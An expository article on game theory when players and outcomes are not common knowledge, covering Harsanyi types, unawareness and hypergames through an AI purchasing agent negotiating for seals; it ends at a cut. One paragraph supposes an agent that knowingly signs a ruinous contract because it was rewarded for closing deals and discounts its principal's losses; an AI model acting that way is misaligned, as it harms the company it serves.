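# Strategic AI agents in interactions where players and outcomes are not commonly known

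## What a game is, and what its players are assumed to know

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists use it to study auctions, price wars and bargaining, and computer scientists use it to study programs that interact with other programs. Most of its models make the strong assumption that every player knows who the other players are, what each player can do, and how much each possible outcome is worth to each player.

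AI agents often know much less about their situation than game theorists normally assume players know. An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that plans and carries out a task with little supervision. For example, a company that makes pumps might give an AI agent the job of buying 10,000 rubber seals by the end of the month. The agent would look for sellers online, and many of them might use their own AI agents to handle sales.

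### The parts of a game

*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) lists four elements of a game: players, actions, payoffs and information. A player is a decision-maker who has preferences over outcomes and whose choices affect the outcome. Actions are the choices open to a player, and an outcome is what follows when each player has chosen an action. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. Information is what each player knows when choosing, including about the other players.

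A game can be written as a triple (N, A, u), where N is the set of players, A is the set of all combinations of their actions, and u gives each player a payoff for each combination. The triple does not specify what the players know, so game theorists usually add an assumption about it, most often that every player knows the whole triple.

Suppose the purchasing agent and one seller's agent have only the price left to settle. Each must send a final position without seeing the other's, and can either give way or hold firm. The purchasing agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

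| | Seller's agent gives way | Seller's agent holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Purchasing agent gives way** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Purchasing agent holds firm** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

These are the payoffs of Chicken, a standard game, in the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001). If both players hold firm, there is no deal and both get nothing.

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the seller's agent gives way, the purchasing agent's best response is to hold firm, for 4 instead of 3. If the seller's agent holds firm, the purchasing agent's best response is to give way, for 2 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player's action is a best response to everyone else's, so no player gains by changing their action alone. This table has two equilibria, and in each,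 one side holds firm while the other gives way. The top left outcome, where both give way, is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 4 by holding firm.

The game has a third equilibrium if the agents can randomise. Let p be the chance that the seller's agent gives way. The purchasing agent then earns 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2 on average by giving way and 4p by holding firm. The two are equal when p is 2/3. If each side gives way two times in three, neither can do better by acting differently. Both hold firm, and the talks collapse, one time in nine.

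Sensible players can still miss all three equilibria. If each agent thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to give way, holding firm is the best choice given that belief, and both end up with nothing. Both knew the payoffs and were wrong only about what the other would do. Reaching an equilibrium by reasoning alone can therefore take more than knowledge of the game. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, cite a 1995 result by Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger that it would be enough for the payoffs, the players' rationality and their beliefs about one another to be common knowledge.

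### What common knowledge adds

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class in which each student has privately learned that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. Once somebody says it aloud in class, the fact is common knowledge.

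The extra levels matter even though the remark told nobody anything new about the instructor. A puzzle that the mathematician J. E. Littlewood published in 1953 shows why. In the encyclopedia's barbecue version, some friends finish a plate of ribs, and two of them, Ann and Bob, have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped their face.

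Everyone at the table already knew that someone had sauce on their face. Ann could see Bob, Bob could see Ann, and the rest could see both. But before the cook spoke, Ann could not be sure that Bob knew it, because if her own face were clean, Bob would see only clean faces. After the announcement, she can reason that if her face were clean, Bob would conclude that he was the messy one and wipe his face at the first ring. He does not, so she must be messy too. Bob reasons the same way, and both reach for a napkin at the second ring. With k messy diners, it takes k rings. Without the announcement, two or more messy diners could hear any number of rings and never work out that they were messy.

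The same thing happens in bargaining. Suppose both agents know that a failed deal is worth nothing to the pump company, but the seller's agent wrongly thinks the purchasing agent believes it has another supplier lined up. The seller's agent will then expect the purchasing agent to hold firm, and will accept a lower price because of this mistake about the other agent's beliefs, even though both agents are right about the payoffs.

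Nobody can think through infinitely many levels one at a time. David Lewis, who gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in 1969, built it from a single fact that meets three conditions. Everyone has reason to believe the fact, it gives everyone reason to think the others believe it too, and everyone draws the same conclusions from it. A public announcement is the typical case. By that standard, a marketplace could make a rule common knowledge by posting a notice that every agent must visibly acknowledge, but not by sending each agent a private message.

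### Harsanyi's types

Bargainers seldom know each other's payoffs, and for a long time game theorists had little to offer them. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, attributed this to an infinite regress. Player 1's choice depends on what she expects player 2's payoffs to be, on what she thinks he expects hers to be, on what she thinks he thinks she expects his to be, and so on. If beliefs are probabilities, the theorist has to specify probabilities over probabilities at every level of the regress. Harsanyi's example was two firms setting prices, where neither knows the other's costs or finances, or how much the other knows.

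His solution was to combine everything private about a player into the player's type. A firm's type covers its costs, its money and what it has learned about its rival. The game begins with a random draw of each player's type from a single probability distribution. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the distribution, which economists now call the common prior. From the prior and its own type, a player can work out how likely each type of opponent is and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Players' beliefs about each other's beliefs also follow from the prior, which ends the regress.

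We can add this to the price negotiation by supposing there are two types of seller. Three quarters of sellers are ordinary, with the payoffs in the table. The other quarter have another customer waiting, so a failed deal is worth 3 to them instead of 0, and they do better by holding firm whatever the purchasing agent does. If the ordinary sellers give way, the purchasing agent expects 4 × 3/4 = 3 from holding firm and 3 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 2.75 from giving way, so it holds firm. Giving way is then the ordinary seller's best response, so this is an equilibrium of the game with types. There is another, in which the purchasing agent gives way and every seller holds firm. In the first equilibrium, one negotiation in four fails even though nobody has made a mistake, because the purchasing agent knew the odds when it took the risk.

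To do that sum, however, the purchasing agent had to know that there were exactly two types of seller, how common each was, what every outcome was worth to each type, and that it was facing one seller and no rival buyers. The seller's agent had to know all this too, and know that the purchasing agent knew it. Harsanyi allowed for uncertainty about private facts but still assumed that the full list of players, types and possible outcomes was common knowledge.

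Harsanyi openly assumed that every player knows every other player's full set of strategies. If one player doubts that another can take some action, his model treats the action as available but gives it a payoff so low that nobody would use it. This handles doubt well, but it doesn't cover a player who has never thought of the action at all, a condition game theorists call unawareness. Harsanyi also wrote that under the formal definition of a game, the players' identity "must always be known from the very beginning". He was discussing a version of his model in which chance picks the players from large populations. He thought this version represented real life best, but conceded that it was not strictly a game. His colleague Reinhard Selten suggested fixing this by counting every possible type as a separate player from the outset. The negotiation above would then have three players, only two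 of whom take part each time.

Critics have mostly objected to the common prior. Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people share a prior, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. People seem to disagree openly all the time, so either their beliefs are not really common knowledge or they never shared a prior. Defenders reply that different beliefs can only come from different information, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may simply restate the assumption. The theory can survive without a common prior. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) contains a proof that a wide class of games still has equilibria when the players' beliefs meet a technical condition, which always holds if the number of types is finite. For an agent on the open internet,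 a list of the possible types seems harder to obtain than a common prior.

Morris (2018), in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, separates two situations that are easily confused. In one, people lack some facts but have common knowledge of the structure of their environment. In the other, for which he reserves the name "incomplete information", there are no common knowledge assumptions at all. Harsanyi's method covers more of the second situation than the small example suggests. According to *The electronic mail game* (1992), Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that, under quite general conditions, a theorist can turn a situation without common knowledge into one of Harsanyi's games by making the set of types large enough. A long enough list of types can therefore represent almost any pattern of players' doubts about each other's doubts, but the theorist still has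 to begin with a fixed set of things for the doubts to be about.

### An agent that buys for a company

The pump company is the purchasing agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation the agent acts for. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect AI agents to shop, compare prices and bargain for people, sometimes dealing with other AI agents. They compare the principal's instructions to an incomplete contract. A company cannot write down what it would want in every situation, so the agent has to fill the gaps.

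Whether such an agent counts as a player is partly an empirical question. Wright and Leyton-Brown call behaviour strategic if it shows some concern for the agent's own payoffs and would change, in at least one game, when only the other side's payoffs change. A purchasing agent that always bargained the same way with a desperate seller as with a comfortable one would fail this test. The evidence on language models was mixed when Hadfield and Koh reviewed it in September 2025. Several experiments had found choices that fit the textbook model of a rational agent, other work disputed that the models have stable preferences, and there was little research on what the models believe about others' beliefs. Treating the purchasing agent as a player is therefore only a working assumption, though a reasonable one. For software, "knowing" something need only mean that the information is available to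 it and can affect what it does.

There are at least four things a buyer's agent may not know. The first is how many rivals it has. If several other buyers want the same seals, refusing to raise its offer may lose them, and if there are none, the seller may badly need the sale. The second is who runs the agent on the other side of the deal. Three apparently competing sellers could all belong to one firm, and Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack the systems of identity and registration that let people and companies hold each other to account. The third is what a contract clause will cost its principal. A promise to cover the seller's losses costs nothing until something breaks, and then it could be ruinous. The fourth is whether the parties will meet again. Pushing for the lowest possible price makes more sense in a single sale than at the start of ten years of orders.

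Any of these could be ordinary uncertainty of the kind Harsanyi handled. An agent that knows it has either two rivals or five, at even odds, can give both cases equal weight when choosing what to do. The problem is harder if the agent has never considered that it might have rivals, or if it is wrongly certain that the three sellers are separate firms.

This matters for safety because an agent that misunderstands the game may do damage while trying to do its job. An agent with bad aims may do the same damage, but it needs a different remedy. Suppose the purchasing agent signs a contract that automatically renews for five years and bars the company from buying seals anywhere else. It may have taken these terms for a formality and assumed they would cost nothing. Or it may have understood them and signed anyway, because its developers had rewarded it for closing deals and it gives the company's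 losses little weight. The signature looks the same in both cases, but a correct estimate of the cost would change the agent's decision only in the first.

A wrong picture of the game is not always separate from a wrong aim. What the principal wants is part of the game, so an agent that has misread its principal has a wrong picture of the game and, in a sense, a wrong aim as well. Hadfield and Koh warn that even the people who build these agents cannot be sure what the agents are optimising, which makes it hard to say afterwards whether the picture or the aim was wrong.

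## Being unaware, being unsure and being wrong

Suppose the purchasing agent has found a seller who promises 10,000 seals by the end of the month. The seals come by sea, and the dockworkers at the port are about to strike. An uncertain agent has thought of a strike and puts the chance at one in five. An agent with a false belief has also thought of it, but it read an old report that the dispute was over and now treats a strike as impossible. An unaware agent has never thought about the port, and its model of the delivery includes only a warehouse and a truck.

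All three agents might sign the same contract, but they need different help. The uncertain agent could use better information, the mistaken one needs a newer report, and the unaware one needs somebody to mention the port. The unaware agent might even read a headline about pay talks at the docks without connecting it to rubber seals.

In *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Under risk, a decision-maker can list everything relevant that might happen and assign each item a probability. Under ambiguity, the list is complete but the probabilities are hard to settle, and under unawareness, the list is incomplete. Being aware of something means having it in mind or taking it into account, so a language model that could write a good essay on dock strikes would still count as unaware of them during a delivery-planning task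 if it left them out. Applying the idea to language models is an inference, since the economists who developed it were not writing about them.

### Why updating cannot fill the gap

Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise the probability of a possibility A after seeing evidence E:

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

The rule needs P(A), the probability the agent gave to A beforehand. Suppose the unaware agent started with an 80% chance that the seals would arrive on time, a 15% chance of a delay at the warehouse and a 5% chance that the truck would break down. The due date passes and nothing arrives. The agent rules out "on time" and scales up the rest, which gives 75% for the warehouse and 25% for the truck. More evidence can shift probability between those two explanations, but the rule can't shift any to the strike, because the agent never assigned the strike a probability.

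*Unawareness, Beliefs and Games* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2007) treats the probability of an event outside a player's vocabulary as undefined rather than zero. An agent that assigns probability zero to a strike is certain that there will be no strike, whereas an agent unaware of strikes has no opinion about whether there will be one.

A theorist might try to keep the usual model by saying that the strike was on the full list all along and the agent just failed to notice it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini found in 1998 that this leads to a contradiction, and Schipper gives a short proof. Let S be the set of all possible states of the world, and let an event be any subset of S. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E has happened, U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not". The proof uses four assumptions:

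- An agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know it: U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event: KU(E) = ∅.
- An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it: U(E) ⊆ UU(E).
- An agent knows whatever is true in every state: K(S) = S.

Together they give U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(S) = ∅, so there is no state in which the agent is unaware of anything. An agent that is unaware of the strike is also unaware of its own unawareness, so it does not know that it does not know it is unaware. But no agent ever knows that it is unaware of the strike, so this lack of knowledge holds in every state. The agent knows whatever holds in every state, so it must know that it does not know it is unaware, which is a contradiction.

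Heifetz, Meier and Schipper avoid the contradiction by using several sets of states, some with a richer vocabulary than others. Schipper illustrates this with a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might take $20 off the price, and a potential buyer knows that an invention might add $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility. The richest set has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and invention. The owner's set has two states, with and without the lawsuit, and the buyer's has two, with and without the invention. Another set has a single state, in which nobody can describe either event, and each side thinks the other sees the world this way.

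At a price of $100, the owner would think they were selling something worth $80 or $100, and the buyer would think they were getting something worth $100 or $120. Heifetz and colleagues proved that such trades can happen even if the players have a common prior. Under a mild condition, though, the two sides cannot both strictly want the trade and be commonly certain that they do.

When someone mentions the port, the agent needs a rule for adding the possibility of a strike to its existing beliefs. The best-known candidate is reverse Bayesianism, which Karni and Vierø introduced in 2013. It keeps the relative probabilities of the old events unchanged. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the formula as π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F), where E and F are any two events the agent already had in mind, π₀ is its old probability and π₁ its new one. If the agent assigns a strike a probability of 20%, its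 other probabilities shrink from 80%, 15% and 5% to 64%, 12% and 4%. The rule does not provide a way to choose the 20%.

Who mentions a possibility can also matter. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who has not thought of every level that a contractor's costs might take. Before she offers him a choice of contracts, he can tell her about levels she has missed. If she has missed only high costs, every contractor with high costs will speak up, because otherwise she would offer him nothing worth accepting. If she has missed only low costs, no contractor will tell her. She therefore hears only about possibilities that make the work look more expensive. Because the contractor's decision to speak is also evidence, Francetich and Schipper apply reverse Bayesianism only to the cost levels that she cannot rule out from it. An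 AI buyer that learned about its market from sellers could end up with the same bias, although the model is not about software.

### A separate game for each party

In 1977 P. G. Bennett proposed the hypergame, a model for conflicts in which the parties do not agree on what the conflict is. Trencsenyi and colleagues define a hypergame as a pair H = (N, {Gᵢ}), where N is the set of parties and Gᵢ is the game as party i perceives it. Each perceived game is a triple Gᵢ = (Nᵢ, Aᵢ, Rᵢ). Nᵢ is the set of players that i thinks are taking part, Aᵢ is the set of combinations of actions that i thinks they can take, and Rᵢ is what i thinks everyone's preferences are. The preferences are rankings of outcomes, because analysts of real conflicts can seldom put a number on what each outcome is worth.

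Trencsenyi and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors between one player who knows all three moves and another who does not know that scissors exists. The second player sees a two-move game in which paper never loses. Hypergame theorists call the unexpected outcomes that can follow "strategic surprise". Trencsenyi and colleagues compare the example to a well-known 1979 hypergame study of the fall of France.

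Bennett's idea can be applied repeatedly, since a party may also have a picture of the other party's picture of the interaction. Wang and colleagues formally defined these levels in 1988. The examples in the table below assume that the seller's contract contains an automatic renewal clause.

| Level | What the model contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One game, which everyone shares | Both agents see the clause and agree on what it does |
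| 1 | A perceived game Gᵢ for each party, with nobody suspecting that the games differ | The purchasing agent sees only a price negotiation, and each agent assumes that the other sees what it sees |
| 2 | Gᵢⱼ, the game that i thinks j perceives | The seller's agent realises that the purchasing agent has missed the clause |
| 3 | Gᵢⱼₖ, the game that i thinks j thinks k perceives | The purchasing agent has spotted the clause, and thinks the seller's agent believes it has not |

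The levels could go on for ever, but Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at three, partly because experiments suggest that people seldom reason further.

The paper also distinguishes three kinds of error. A party underperceives if its picture leaves out something real and overperceives if its picture includes something that isn't there. Any other mismatch, such as getting a rival's preferences in the wrong order, is a misperception. Overperception doesn't quite fit the basic definition, which makes Nᵢ a subset of N. Under that definition a party can overlook a player but cannot imagine one that doesn't exist, so overperceiving players requires the later, more general version.

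Hypergames are flexible because they put few constraints on how the perceived games relate to one another. For the same reason, they distinguish poorly between unawareness and false belief. If the port strike is absent from the purchasing agent's game, the agent may have dismissed it or never thought of it, and the hypergame is the same in both cases.

### A separate game for each chain of views

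Feinberg (2020), in *Games with Unawareness*, sets stricter conditions on how the players' views of the game fit together. He starts with the game as an all-seeing modeller would write it, then assigns a game to every chain of views. If b is the purchasing agent and c is the seller's agent, the chain b stands for the game as the purchasing agent sees it, and bc for the game that the purchasing agent thinks the seller's agent sees. Longer chains such as bcb continue the pattern.

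For a chain v, write G(v) for the game at that chain, I(v) for its players, Aᵢ(v) for player i's actions and uᵢ(v) for player i's payoffs. If w is another chain, vw means v followed by w. V is the set of chains that matter. The collection of games G(v), for all v in V, is a game with unawareness if it meets four conditions.

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | A view takes account of how somebody sees the game exactly when it counts them as a player | For every v in V: vj ∈ V if and only if j ∈ I(v) |
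| C2 | If I think you have a player or an action in mind, I have it in mind too | If vw ∈ V, then v ∈ V, ∅ ≠ I(vw) ⊆ I(v), and ∅ ≠ Aᵢ(vw) ⊆ Aᵢ(v) for every i in I(vw) |
| C3 | My view of how you see the game is the same as my view of how you think you see it | If vjw ∈ V, then vjjw ∈ V and G(vjw) = G(vjjw) |
| C4 | If a view leaves out some players, its payoffs must still match the larger game for some choice of actions by those players | For every combination of actions a in G(vw) there is a completion a′ in G(v), which adds actions for the missing players, with uᵢ(vw)(a) = uᵢ(v)(a′) for every i in I(vw) |

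C2, the most important of the conditions, means that the purchasing agent cannot think the seller's agent is considering a renewal clause unless the purchasing agent has thought of renewal clauses itself. Applying the condition from the modeller's game downwards makes every game an agent perceives a version of the real one that may have parts missing but has none added.

C4 deals with payoffs that may depend on people the agent has never heard of. If the purchasing agent has overlooked a rival buyer, the payoffs it expects must be ones that could occur if the rival took a particular action, such as staying out of the market. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, objected to an earlier version of this idea, in which the missing player had a default action. They did not see what the default should be in general, or why two players who had both overlooked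 the same person should assume the same default.

C4 also prevents a restricted view from introducing new payoffs, so an agent that knows every player and action but is wrong about a price doesn't fit the basic model. Feinberg has a separate version, with types like Harsanyi's, for uncertainty about payoffs and about what others are aware of.

He could have put all of this into one large set of types. He prefers chains because in Harsanyi's approach every player who modeled the situation would build the same set of types from the same players, actions and payoffs, whereas here the players do not start from the same ones. He proved that the situation as seen from any chain is itself a game with unawareness that meets the same conditions, so the players reason with the same kind of model as the theorist.

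The drawback is that a game can contain infinitely many different views, even when only one of its three players has a choice to make, as an example from Feinberg shows. A stronger form of C2 keeps the number finite, but it requires, roughly, that no player thinks another is aware of something the other is unaware of. This rules out agents that overestimate their counterparts' awareness.

### Awareness that changes during play

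Negotiations have many steps, and an agent can learn of a possibility partway through. Halpern and Rêgo therefore start from a game tree, a diagram in which every node is a point where somebody moves and every branch is a move. The moves that lead to a node are its history. An augmented game is a tree that also records, at each node, which histories the player about to move is aware of. That set can grow during play. For example, an investor who uses an obscure trading strategy may reveal the strategy to everyone watching. In the basic model, players never forget a history they were once aware of.

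The model needs more than one game tree, because a player can only describe the parts of the game it knows about. The full model is a triple (𝒢, Γᵐ, ℱ). 𝒢 is a set of augmented games, and Γᵐ is the game in 𝒢 that describes what is really going on. Given a game and a history in it, ℱ returns the game that the player about to move believes is the real one, along with the points in that game where the player thinks it might be.

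The running example has two players. A can end the game by moving down or pass to B by moving across, and B can then also go down or across. Both know every move, but A thinks that, with probability p, B has never thought of going down. The model needs three trees. The modeller's tree has all the moves. A's tree starts with a chance event that determines whether B is aware of the down move. The third tree leaves out B's down move, and an unaware B would believe everyone was playing that game.

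In an ordinary game, a strategy covers every situation that could arise, but a player cannot plan for discovering a move it is unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player a separate strategy for each game it might come to believe it is playing. For example, a purchasing agent would bargain one way while it thought only the price was at stake, and another way once the seller's agent mentioned a renewal fee.

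The framework can also cover false beliefs. Halpern and Rêgo relax some of their conditions to allow players to be wrong about the payoffs, who moves next and what the others have observed. In the most general version, each player may have in mind a game that has little in common with the real one.

### Suspecting that something is missing

People often know that their understanding of a situation is incomplete without knowing what is missing. This is consistent with the assumption that nobody knows they are unaware of a particular event. A buyer can think "there may be something in this contract that I haven't considered", but not "I haven't considered the renewal clause", because that thought would bring the clause to mind.

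Halpern and Rêgo model this suspicion with placeholders called virtual moves. If player i suspects that j has a move at some node that i can't identify, i's tree contains a virtual move for j there. The tree then describes the consequences as well as i can, which may mean only guessing the payoffs. j may in fact have no such move. A player can also give itself a virtual move if it expects to discover new options later.

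They compare this to a chess program. The rules define every possible continuation, but there are far too many to examine, so the program searches to a certain depth and then estimates how good the position is. The estimate stands in for everything beyond that depth, just as a virtual move stands in for what a player cannot see coming next.

Such placeholders can change what a player does. In one of their examples, a country at war may become more willing to make peace if it suspects its enemy has some unknown new technology. Another player may put off a decision, hoping to learn about more options first.

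A purchasing agent could use the same device. Suppose it adds a placeholder for "some term in this contract that I have not understood", with a 2% chance of costing the company $50,000. The expected loss is $1,000, so paying a lawyer $300 to read the contract would be worthwhile if the lawyer was likely to catch the problem. The agent can't examine terms it hasn't thought of, but it could estimate the 2% from how often past contracts produced nasty surprises. Halpern and Rêgo don't test this on software in their paper. In Feinberg's basic model, the placeholder would violate C2 unless the modeller's game also contained it.

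### Is unawareness just probability zero?

Formal tools for modelling unawareness may seem unnecessary. An agent that assigns probability zero to a strike will ignore strikes when it chooses, and so will an agent that has never thought of them. If the two always act alike, Harsanyi's methods should be enough. Feinberg admits that it has been difficult to imagine a situation that a theorist could not model with those methods.

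He even shows how to translate normal-form games with unawareness, in which each player makes a single choice without seeing the others', into standard Bayesian games. Every chain of views becomes a possible state of the world, and each player has one type for every chain that ends with that player. A player of a given type is certain that the real game is the one at that type's chain, and is also certain of the other players' types. Actions that a chain leaves out get payoffs so low that no player would choose them, as in Harsanyi's model.

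In an equilibrium of that game, every type does the best it can given its beliefs. Feinberg proved that these equilibria match a solution he calls extended rationalizability. Each player chooses a best response, in the game as it perceives it, to what it expects the others to do. It also expects the others to choose best responses to their own expectations, and so on. His other solution, extended Nash equilibrium, also requires that if two chains of views agree about the game and about how everybody sees it, they agree about what everybody will do. This makes extended Nash equilibrium a narrower prediction, and the Bayesian game does not reproduce it.

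The price negotiation from earlier shows the difference. Two agents that know the whole table can still both hold firm, each expecting the other to give way. Each agent's expectation makes sense given its belief that the other expects it to hold firm. The collapse of the deal is therefore extended rationalizable, and it is an equilibrium of the translated Bayesian game. It is not an extended Nash equilibrium. Both agents see the same table at every level, so an extended Nash equilibrium requires them to share a single prediction, and only the table's three ordinary equilibria qualify.

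The mismatch in that example shows that the translation loses track of which views coincide. It does not by itself prove that unaware agents behave differently from agents who assign zero probabilities, because nobody in the example is unaware of anything. Feinberg answers that a theorist could recover which views coincide only by comparing beliefs at every level, which would mean rebuilding the game with unawareness.

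A theorem by Halpern and Rêgo gives the sceptic some support. They convert any of their games into a standard one by splitting each player into several, one for each game the player might believe in, much as Selten suggested counting every type as a separate player. The equilibria of the two games then correspond one to one. A standard game can therefore reproduce the predictions, at least for their version of equilibrium, but only someone who already knew everything the players were missing could write that game down.

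A better reason to distinguish unawareness from zero probability is that they affect learning differently. Bayes' rule multiplies by the old probability, so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero after any evidence the agent thought possible. A simple test is to ask an agent whether it has thought of a dock strike. The question should have no effect on an agent that already gave strikes probability zero, but it may well change the beliefs of one that was unaware of them. Two purchasing agents that have signed identical contracts all year could start signing different ones once asked about strikes.

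The test has a drawback, because asking the question makes the agent aware of strikes. Unlike a person, a software agent can be copied, so a tester could ask one copy the question, not ask a second, and compare what they do. A difference would suggest that the agent had not been taking strikes into account, although a language model might also treat the question as a hint about what the tester wanted.

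### Hypergames in work on software agents

Trencsenyi and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "hypergame theory" to find out how hypergames had been used in multi-agent systems. By April 2026 the search gave 380 results. They removed duplicates, papers in other languages, other surveys and papers that only mentioned the idea. They then excluded studies in which the hypergame helped an outside analyst but had no effect on any agent, which left 49 papers.

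Cybersecurity was the largest field. A typical problem is where to place decoys so that an attacker plans around a network that doesn't exist. Other papers dealt with robots and drones, including self-driving cars that must allow for drivers who cannot see them. Of the 49 papers, 33 modelled repeated interactions and 16 a single round. This is a change from early hypergame studies, which mostly looked back at one past conflict.

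Nearly half of the studies were theoretical, 12 were experiments, and 15 were practical, meaning the researchers built something deployable and tried it in realistic simulations or settings modelled on real life. Deeply nested beliefs are harder to implement than to define, and nine of the 15 practical studies used simplified versions of the theory. The research community is small, and one group of co-authors produced 11 of the papers.

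According to the survey, there is no general language for describing hypergames that an agent could use while making a decision. The most recent attempt handles only two-player games written as tables, and treats the players as fixed parts of the problem. Only three of the 49 papers explain how the agent is built. Few combine perceived games with probabilities, which an agent would need if it were unsure which game its counterpart perceived.

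Language models appear in only a handful of studies. One tested whether agents built on them reason like people in guessing games, and another used hypergames to detect coalitions from what the participants wrote. Trencsenyi and colleagues think the theory could help to describe and reduce misunderstandings between AI agents, but they present this as an opportunity rather than a result. They searched for a single phrase, so they would have missed papers that study the same problem under the name "unawareness". They sort the papers into six fields, none of which is commerce, so anyone building a hypergame model for the purchasing agent would find little to copy.

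## What happens when each side acts on its own version of the game

Knowing which game each player perceives isn't enough to predict what they will do. In an ordinary game, a theorist would look for a Nash equilibrium, because no player would want to change strategy even after learning the others' strategies. Halpern and Rêgo point out that this reasoning fails when a player is unaware of a move. In their running example, A can end the game at once and get 1. In one equilibrium of the ordinary game, A instead moves across, which passes the turn to B, and B moves down. But if A is unaware that B can move down, A expects B to move across too, which would leave A with 0, so A ends the game. Telling A that B planned to move down would also reveal that the move existed.

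The usual remedy is to keep the idea of a best response but apply it inside each player's perceived game.

### Alice's secret action

In the first example in *Games with Unawareness*, Alice and Bob each have three actions and choose at the same time. Alice's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 | Bob plays b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays a1** | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
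| **Alice plays a2** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Alice plays a3** | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

If this table were common knowledge, Alice would play a2 and Bob would play b1. Alice would never play a1, because playing a2 a quarter of the time and a3 the rest of the time gives her a higher average payoff whatever Bob does. Once Bob rules out a1, he does better by choosing b1 or b3 with equal probability than by playing b2. Once Alice rules out b2, she always gets more from a2 than from a3, and Bob's best response to a2 is b1. Each gets 2, and this is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

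Now suppose that both players know the whole table, but Alice thinks Bob has never thought of a3. She may think this because a3 is a secret or because Bob is new. Even if he had studied past games, he might not have seen a3, since players who kept to the equilibrium would never have used it. But somebody has told Bob about a3, and he knows that Alice thinks he is unaware of it.

| Who is choosing | Game in that player's mind | What the player expects | Payoffs compared | Best response |
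|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, as Alice imagines him | The table without a3 | Alice plays a1 | b1 gives 2, b2 gives 3, b3 gives 2 | b2 |
| Alice | The whole table | Bob plays b2 | a1 gives 3, a2 gives 2, a3 gives 4 | a3 |
| The real Bob | The whole table | Alice plays a3 | b1 gives 0, b2 gives 0, b3 gives 1 | b3 |

Alice plays a3 expecting 4, and Bob plays b3. Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1. Both knew every action and payoff, and each made the best choice given their beliefs. Alice was wrong only about what Bob knew, but Bob, who made no mistake, still got half of what the ordinary equilibrium would have given him.

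In the first row of the reasoning, Alice imagines a Bob who expects a1 because, in the table without a3, a1 and b2 are best responses to each other. However, a2 and b1 are also best responses to each other in that table. If Alice expected b1, her best response in the whole table would be a2, and both players would get 2 after all. Feinberg has her expect b2 because a1 and b2 would give both players more than a2 and b1. The bad result therefore depends on Alice's guess about which equilibrium the imagined Bob has in mind, as well as on her mistake about what the real Bob knows.

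Feinberg's general solution is the extended Nash equilibrium. For each chain of views v, let σ(v) be the combination of actions expected at that view, and let σᵢ(v) be player i's part of it. As before, G(v) is the game perceived at v, and vi is the chain v followed by i. An extended Nash equilibrium meets three requirements:

- σᵢ(v) = σᵢ(vi). What a view expects of player i is what i would do in the game that the view thinks i perceives.
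- σᵢ(vi) is a best response, in the game G(vi), to what σ(vi) says the others will do.
- Two views that agree about the game at every level expect the same actions.

A is Alice's view, B is Bob's, and AB is the view Alice attributes to Bob. The equilibrium in the example has σ(AB) = (a1, b2), σ(A) = (a3, b2) and σ(B) = (a3, b3). Each player acts on their own view, so Alice plays a3 and Bob plays b3. Bob predicts this outcome correctly, but Alice expects him to play b2.

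### When it pays to speak up

A player can also gain by being right about what a counterpart knows. *Quantum Penny Flip game with unawareness* (Frackiewicz, 2018) gives an example in which Bob is the one who is mistaken.

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **a2** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **a3** | 4, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both players know this table, but Bob thinks Alice is unaware of a3, and Alice knows he thinks so. Without a3, the best equilibrium for both is a2 and b1, so Bob plays b1 and expects 3. Alice plays a3 and gets 4, leaving Bob with 0. If the table were common knowledge, every equilibrium would give each of them 2.

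Alice has no reason to correct Bob here. But in Feinberg's game, Bob would gain by convincing Alice that he knows about a3, because the whole table could then become common knowledge and he would get 2 instead of 1. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Rêgo and Halpern, 2007) describes a similar case in which the players end up with −10 and −1. The second player knows about a move that the first thinks is secret. If she could tell him that she knows, they would get 1 each. If her payoff from the original outcome were 3 instead of −1, she would do better to keep quiet.

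The players cannot send messages in any of these games. To find out whether they would correct each other, a theorist would have to add messages to the list of actions and then ask whether the recipients would believe them.

### Existence, and a stricter kind of equilibrium

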